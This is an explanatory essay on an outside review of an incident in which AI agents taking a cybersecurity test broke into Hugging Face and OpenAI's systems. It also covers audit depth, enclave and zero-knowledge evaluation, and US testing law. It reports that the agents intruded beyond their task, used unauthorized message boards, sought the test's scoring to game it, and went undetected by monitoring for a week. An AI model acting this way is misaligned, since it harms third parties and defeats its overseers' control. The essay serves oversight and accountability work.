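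Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, and if the average were 2 million, one person reading 20,000 tokens an hour would need 65 working years. The reviewers gave most of the reading to AI agents, mainly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. A model from another company would have had less in common with the agents it was judging, but using one could have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

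### What OpenAI put out of reach

About 90% of the transcripts in the larger set came from an internal research model that the reviewers could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling a model that has just attacked another company is an obvious safety measure, but it meant the reviewers could only read what the model had done, not rerun it under different conditions.

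This mattered when they asked whether the test itself had contributed to the attack. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, which included some impossible tasks. The best way to find out whether and how much those tasks contributed would be to retest the same model without them.

OpenAI also set the investigation period, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from its last week. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July.

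Within those dates the reviewers could answer seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test contributed.

The first six questions resemble ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is fair, but it is also the most likely to shift some of the blame outside the company, since other researchers had designed the test.

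The agreed scope excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had also set narrow limits for METR's earlier review of OpenAI's safety experiments on an open-weight model, with guidelines that specified which recommendations were in scope (METR, 2025).

The most important exclusion was probably that of safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week later. OpenAI's technical report describes how its monitoring failed, but the outside reviewers did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

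### The redaction statement

OpenAI agreed at the start that the reviewers could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to OpenAI had more than 100. They paraphrased the rest and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures, including details of how long the transcripts were, and part of one agent's name. Like Pachocki's statement about Astra's depth, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a comparison without a number, describing the locked-up model as "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol".

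The reviewers state on the cover of their report that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The two sides tried to agree on how to describe each redaction. The reviewers included the notice so that readers would know whether anything important had been removed without a description.

The statement gave the reviewers some leverage. If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let them mention it, they could not have made the statement honestly, and readers could have taken its absence as a warning. This works only if readers know to look for the statement, so other reviews would need to use the same wording.

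It is also narrower than it may seem, because it covers only redactions that were important to the reviewers' conclusions, and those conclusions answer the seven agreed questions. A deleted sentence about how training had encouraged the agents to cheat might interest the public a great deal without affecting any of the seven answers. Because readers can't see the deleted text, they also have to trust the reviewers' judgment of what was important.

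### Was the review independent?

Critics objected that no other industry would call such a report independent. An airline, for example, does not choose which hours of a crash investigators may study or remove facts from their findings. OpenAI controlled the dates, the data and the redactions, and could decline to invite METR next time, yet it could still take credit for bringing in outsiders. Some critics wanted neutral investigators with a legal right of access after serious incidents.

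The reviewers' own account supports part of this case. OpenAI commented on the draft as well as making redactions, and the reviewers edited "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to the comments. In June, by contrast, METR had said that OpenAI's review did not change its tone. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

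The reviewers stand by their conclusions. They considered OpenAI very forthcoming, particularly in sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting them back when they found gaps, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. No law obliged OpenAI to let them in, so a harsher approach might have meant no access at all.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work as a third-party assessment that informed the company's own analysis, and promises an independent report. In an earlier post on external testing, OpenAI argued that outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation".

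The reviewers told the public things that OpenAI's report left out. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report contained none of the agents' real messages, while Wijk and colleagues quoted many. Wijk and colleagues also corrected a common account of the agents' motive. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would be scored.

The critics are right about the power OpenAI held, though there is no evidence that it used that power to change a finding. The report is good evidence of what the agents did that week, but not of how OpenAI runs its tests, which OpenAI did not let the reviewers examine. The arrangement looked more fragile after October, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, for reasons the two sides dispute.

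### Grading how much an auditor saw

Reviewers could improve such reviews by telling readers how deep they went. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", with higher levels requiring more access and relying less on the company's word. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system. At the highest, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them.

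An auditor's access affects how well she can check a claim such as OpenAI's statement that the depth of its models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. With little access, she could ask a senior engineer to confirm it in writing. With more, she could read the code and count the layers herself. With still more, she could check that the model she had examined was the one customers were using, and repeat the check after each update.

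The auditor sees the confidential information at every level except perhaps the first, but publishes only a conclusion and how thorough the audit was. The August investigation would rank fairly low on this scale because it was short and the reviewers repeatedly had to write that "OpenAI stated" something they could not verify.

### Hiding the test as well as the model

Evaluators also have secrets to keep from developers. Suppose an evaluator has 500 questions that test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. If the developer sees them, it can train the model to refuse those 500 and little else. In *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025), Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne call this the problem of mutual privacy. They argue that existing arrangements protect developers inadequately and evaluators even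 less. When METR visited OpenAI, for example, the reviewers ran their analysis on OpenAI's models, so the company could have seen what they were asking.

A secure enclave is one possible solution. This is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner should not be able to read. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that puts the questions to the model and outputs only a score.
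2. The developer encrypts the weights, and the evaluator encrypts the questions.
3. The chip produces a signed statement that it is running exactly the agreed program.
4. Both sides check the statement, then send the enclave the keys to decrypt their files.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes everything else.

This method hides the weights from the evaluator and the questions from the developer. It could also settle a narrow dispute about architecture. A program could run two models, count the layers each token passes through, and output only whether one model is more than twice as deep as the other.

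OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted an enclave evaluation with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using a small public model as a stand-in. A frontier model would be harder to evaluate this way because it runs on many chips at once. In 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could defeat several commercial enclaves, which is a problem when one of the parties owns the machine. An enclave also proves only which file the program tested, so a developer could supply a safer model than the one it sells unless someone compares the two.

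Another approach is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could prove that a model with hidden weights earned a certain score on a test. Anyone can check the proof without trusting a chip, but the developer must run the test and therefore sees the questions. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the model, so researchers have used the method on models much smaller than today's frontier systems.

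| Method | Hidden from the evaluator | Hidden from the developer | What people have tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries through an API | Weights and design | Nothing, unless the developer agrees not to keep the queries | Routine, including METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Visit under an NDA | Whatever the developer holds back | Little, if the work runs on its systems | METR's investigation at OpenAI |
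| Secure enclave | Weights | Test questions | A pilot with a small public model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights | Nothing, because it runs the test | Models far smaller than frontier ones |

Enclaves and proofs suit questions that both sides can write down in advance. They would have been little help in the August investigation, where the reviewers learned what to look for by reading transcripts and talking to staff. That kind of work still needs someone the developer trusts with its secrets and the public trusts to report honestly.

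### Federal testers and the 2026 framework

The US government also tests models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, does much of this work under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute.

Federal employees risk more than METR's if they leak a developer's secrets. A METR researcher who reveals a developer's design breaks a contract and may face a trade-secret lawsuit. A federal employee who reveals a trade secret learned at work, without legal authority, commits a crime under section 1905 of Title 18. The employee faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be fired.

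The Freedom of Information Act's fourth exemption lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information from people who request government records. In Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader (2019), the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers commercial information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company doesn't have to show that publication would cause it substantial harm. An agency could probably withhold a developer's account of its architecture, and perhaps some of the agency's own test results if they would reveal what the developer had told it.

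In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) argues that it has become a licensing system in practice. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

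METR's readers at least know who could edit its reports. By contrast, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework as of early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026).

Congress may replace the voluntary arrangement. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported in June that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, was preparing a bill to require testing of frontier models. Unless such a law also made testers publish their findings, section 1905 and the exemption for confidential information would still apply, and the public might learn no more than it does now.
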